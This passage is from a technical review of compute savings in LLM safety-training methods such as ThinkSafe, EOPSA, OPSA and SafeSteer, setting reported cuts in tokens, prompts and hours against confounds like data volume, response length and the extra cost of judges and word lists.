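The thousands of bits in the second premise are therefore information about what the teacher would write, not about what is safe. This explains why self-distillation can work quickly but is also risky. The student only has to copy behaviour that the model already shows under a different prompt, but one wrong label can produce hundreds of wrong targets. Having many targets doesn't correct the error, because they all result from the same mistake. A mistaken judge or search can mislead the student in the same way.

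Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, suggest that when checked examples are scarce, a sparse reward is most useful for training a model that can explore and find better behaviour, while a teacher's token-level signal is better for passing on what that model has found. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, treat the choice of teacher and, in self-distillation, what to put in the teacher's context as open questions.

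### The savings by unit

Papers measure savings in prompts, generated tokens, trained tokens or hours, and a large cut in one can come with only a small cut in another. A "trained token" here is a token position that contributes to the loss.

| Comparison | Unit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe with GRPO | Hours, including data generation | 86% |
| ThinkSafe with on-policy self-distillation | Hours, including data generation | 92% |
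| EOPSA with OPSA | Training data | 95% |
| EOPSA with OPSA | Trained tokens per response | 99% |
| EOPSA with OPSA | Generation time | 94% |
| EOPSA with OPSA | Training time | 97% |
| EOPSA with plain self-distillation, equal data | Trained tokens per response | 99% |
| EOPSA with plain self-distillation, equal data | Generation time | 49% |
| EOPSA with plain self-distillation, equal data | Training time | 28% |
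| SafeSteer with earlier methods | Training prompts | Over 99% |
| Self-distillation with GRPO, mathematics | Maximum tokens generated per problem | 99% |

The last row comes from Zhao and colleagues. Their student generated one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000, so GRPO's token allowance was 125 times as large. The problems also suited GRPO poorly, since within 100 steps more than half of its batches gave no training signal. Easier or better-matched problems would probably have narrowed the gap.

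The two methods also need different labels. GRPO needs only the correct final answer to each problem, but the self-distillation teacher needs a worked solution. Zhao and colleagues took the solutions from a public dataset in which a stronger model had written the reasoning. Self-distillation has less of a disadvantage in safety training, which requires no worked solutions.

### ThinkSafe saves time by writing its data once

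*ThinkSafe* has the clearest comparison in hours. On Qwen3-0.6B, its method took 3.05 hours (2.6 for training and 0.45 for data generation). GRPO took 21.3 hours, about seven times as long.

On-policy self-distillation took 37.2 hours, 75% longer than GRPO, even though it provides a separate target at every token. More information per episode therefore did not make training faster. Both methods need new responses throughout training, and on-policy self-distillation also needs the teacher to process each one. This was so slow that *ThinkSafe* had to cap the responses at 4,096 tokens. In ThinkSafe's own method, the frozen copy writes each response once, and the student then trains on the same text three times.

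The version of ThinkSafe with matched probabilities uses a dense signal without fresh text, which helps separate the training time each one adds. It took 3.45 hours in total, only 24 minutes more than plain ThinkSafe, so a dense signal over the whole vocabulary can add little training time. On-policy training is slow mostly because it has to keep generating and processing new responses.

The timings come from one small model, trained with LoRA on two H100 GPUs, and the on-policy method ran on custom code that others might be able to speed up. The timings also cover complete runs, and GRPO may have reached most of its final safety well before 21.3 hours. If so, stopping it early would have reduced ThinkSafe's advantage.

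### Why 99% fewer tokens does not mean 99% less time

On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSA trains on an average of 797.21 tokens per response and EOPSA trains on 7.41:

1 − 7.41 ÷ 797.21 = 0.991

This is a 99% cut in trained tokens. *EOPSA* also reports 94% less generation time and 97% less training time than OPSA, and these time savings appear to come from the smaller number of tokens.

But EOPSA also used about 95% less data. It trained on 6,400 responses (200 steps of 32), while three passes through 40,000 prompts, roughly ThinkSafe's schedule, would use 120,000. A run that uses about 5% of the responses will save about 95% of the time, however it treats individual tokens. The saving is still real, because EOPSA was safer than OPSA on all three models. However, the team ran OPSA with its official settings and did not test how safe OPSA would have been after 6,400 responses.

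The comparison with plain self-distillation avoids this problem because both methods used the same hardware, amount of data and number of steps. EOPSA still trained on 99% fewer tokens (7.41 instead of 653.69), but its generation time was only 49% lower and its training time only 28% lower.

Leaving 99% of positions out of the loss removes their targets but very little of the computation, because a model can't skip the text between the selected tokens. To train on the token at position 100, the student first has to write the 99 tokens before it. The student and the teacher then both have to process those tokens to calculate their predictions at position 100. The update also runs back through the student's calculations for the earlier positions, because the later prediction depends on them.

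Even the 28% saving may have little to do with token selection. With the adaptive length limit but no token filter, the average response fell from 653.69 to 472.75 tokens, also a 28% reduction. If training time is roughly proportional to length, shorter responses could account for the whole saving. *EOPSA* credits the filter for the faster training but does not report the training time without it.

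Generation time depends even less directly on the number of tokens. The table shows results for different length limits, all without the token filter.

| Length limit | Tokens per response | Generation time (hours) | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 0.18 | 80.3% |
| 64 | 64 | 0.23 | 83.3% |
| 128 | 128 | 0.26 | 84.2% |
| 1,024 | 607 | 0.42 | 82.8% |
| Adaptive | 473 | 0.28 | 86.1% |

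Going from 32 to 607 tokens per response multiplies the amount of text by 19 but the time by only 2.3, presumably because each step has some fixed overhead and GPUs generate many responses in parallel.

The simplest way to save time in the table is to generate shorter responses. Plain self-distillation with a limit of 4,096 tokens made 83.5% of responses safe, and a limit of 64 tokens did almost exactly as well. If the adaptive schedule's 0.28 hours is about half of what plain self-distillation needed, then plain self-distillation took around 0.55 hours to generate its responses. The 64-token limit would have cut that by more than half without any rescue rates or word lists, so the filter mainly improves safety rather than speed.

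These savings are small in absolute terms, since half of 0.55 hours is about 16 minutes on two H200 GPUs. In *ThinkSafe*, a complete run of on-policy self-distillation took 37.2 hours on a model about a third of the size, so training time depends heavily on the schedule and the code as well as the method.

### Counting SafeSteer's prompts

Li and colleagues emphasise that SafeSteer trains on 100 harmful prompts, less than 1% of what the earlier methods in their comparison used. The total number of training prompts is somewhat higher.

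| Stage | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the refusal direction | 160 harmful and 160 harmless | None |
| Choosing the 50 tokens | The same 160 harmless | 1,280, cut off after five or seven tokens |
| Training | 100 harmful | 800 complete |

Including its set-up, SafeSteer needs only 420 prompts and 2,080 responses. The set-up uses three times as many prompts as the training, but its responses are short, with at most 8,960 tokens in total, so they add little computation.

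However, its four chat models already refused nearly all the harmful requests, so they had little left to learn. The reasoning models in EOPSA's main comparison gave unsafe responses 29% to 55% of the time before training, so a hundred prompts might not be enough for them.

The number of prompts is also a poor guide to computing time, because SafeSteer generates eight responses per prompt while EOPSA and OPSA generate one. SafeSteer uses a sixty-fourth as many training prompts as EOPSA (100 versus 6,400) but generates an eighth as many responses (800 versus 6,400).

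### Costs outside the headline figures

Most of these methods depend on work that happens before training or alongside it, which a figure for prompts or trained tokens doesn't include:

- **Judges.** In EOPSA's comparison, GRPO needed Llama Guard to score responses to harmful prompts and GPT-4o to score the rest. SAVeR² needs GPT-4o's grades and another model's guidelines. OPSA and SafeSteer use no judge during training, which is a genuine saving.
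- **Search.** Building the trees took most of STAIR's 30 hours.
- **Prompt and instruction selection.** SAVeR² measures the difficulty of its candidate prompts before reinforcement learning starts, and OPSA's developers compared candidate instructions.
- **Word lists.** To make EOPSA's lists for a model family, a language model has to sort the token pairs at the 16 positions with the highest divergence in each sample response, then check the finished lists.
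- **Monitoring.** With 100 validation prompts, each of EOPSA's checks of the rescue rate at three lengths would require 300 responses and 300 judgements, compared with 1,600 training responses between checks.

Some of this extra work only has to be done once. A developer who trains many models from one family can reuse the word lists, so the time spent making them becomes negligible per model. But for a single run that saves 16 minutes of generation, making the lists could take longer than that.

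A fair comparison would give each method the same starting model, prompts, labels and hardware, and similar tuning effort. It would measure the total time each method needs to reach a given rate of harmful responses while keeping over-refusal and the loss of reasoning accuracy within set limits. It would report one-off work separately and repeat each run, since differences of a few points can be noise.

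EOPSA's comparison with plain self-distillation meets several of these conditions, but on Qwen3-1.7B EOPSA ended at 91% safety and plain self-distillation at 83%. EOPSA may have passed 83% long before its last step, so the figures of 49% and 28% could understate the saving. Plain ThinkSafe was also safer than GRPO at the end of training, but its sevenfold saving in time came with a small loss of reasoning accuracy. The version with matched probabilities avoided most of that loss and still took less than a sixth of GRPO's time.
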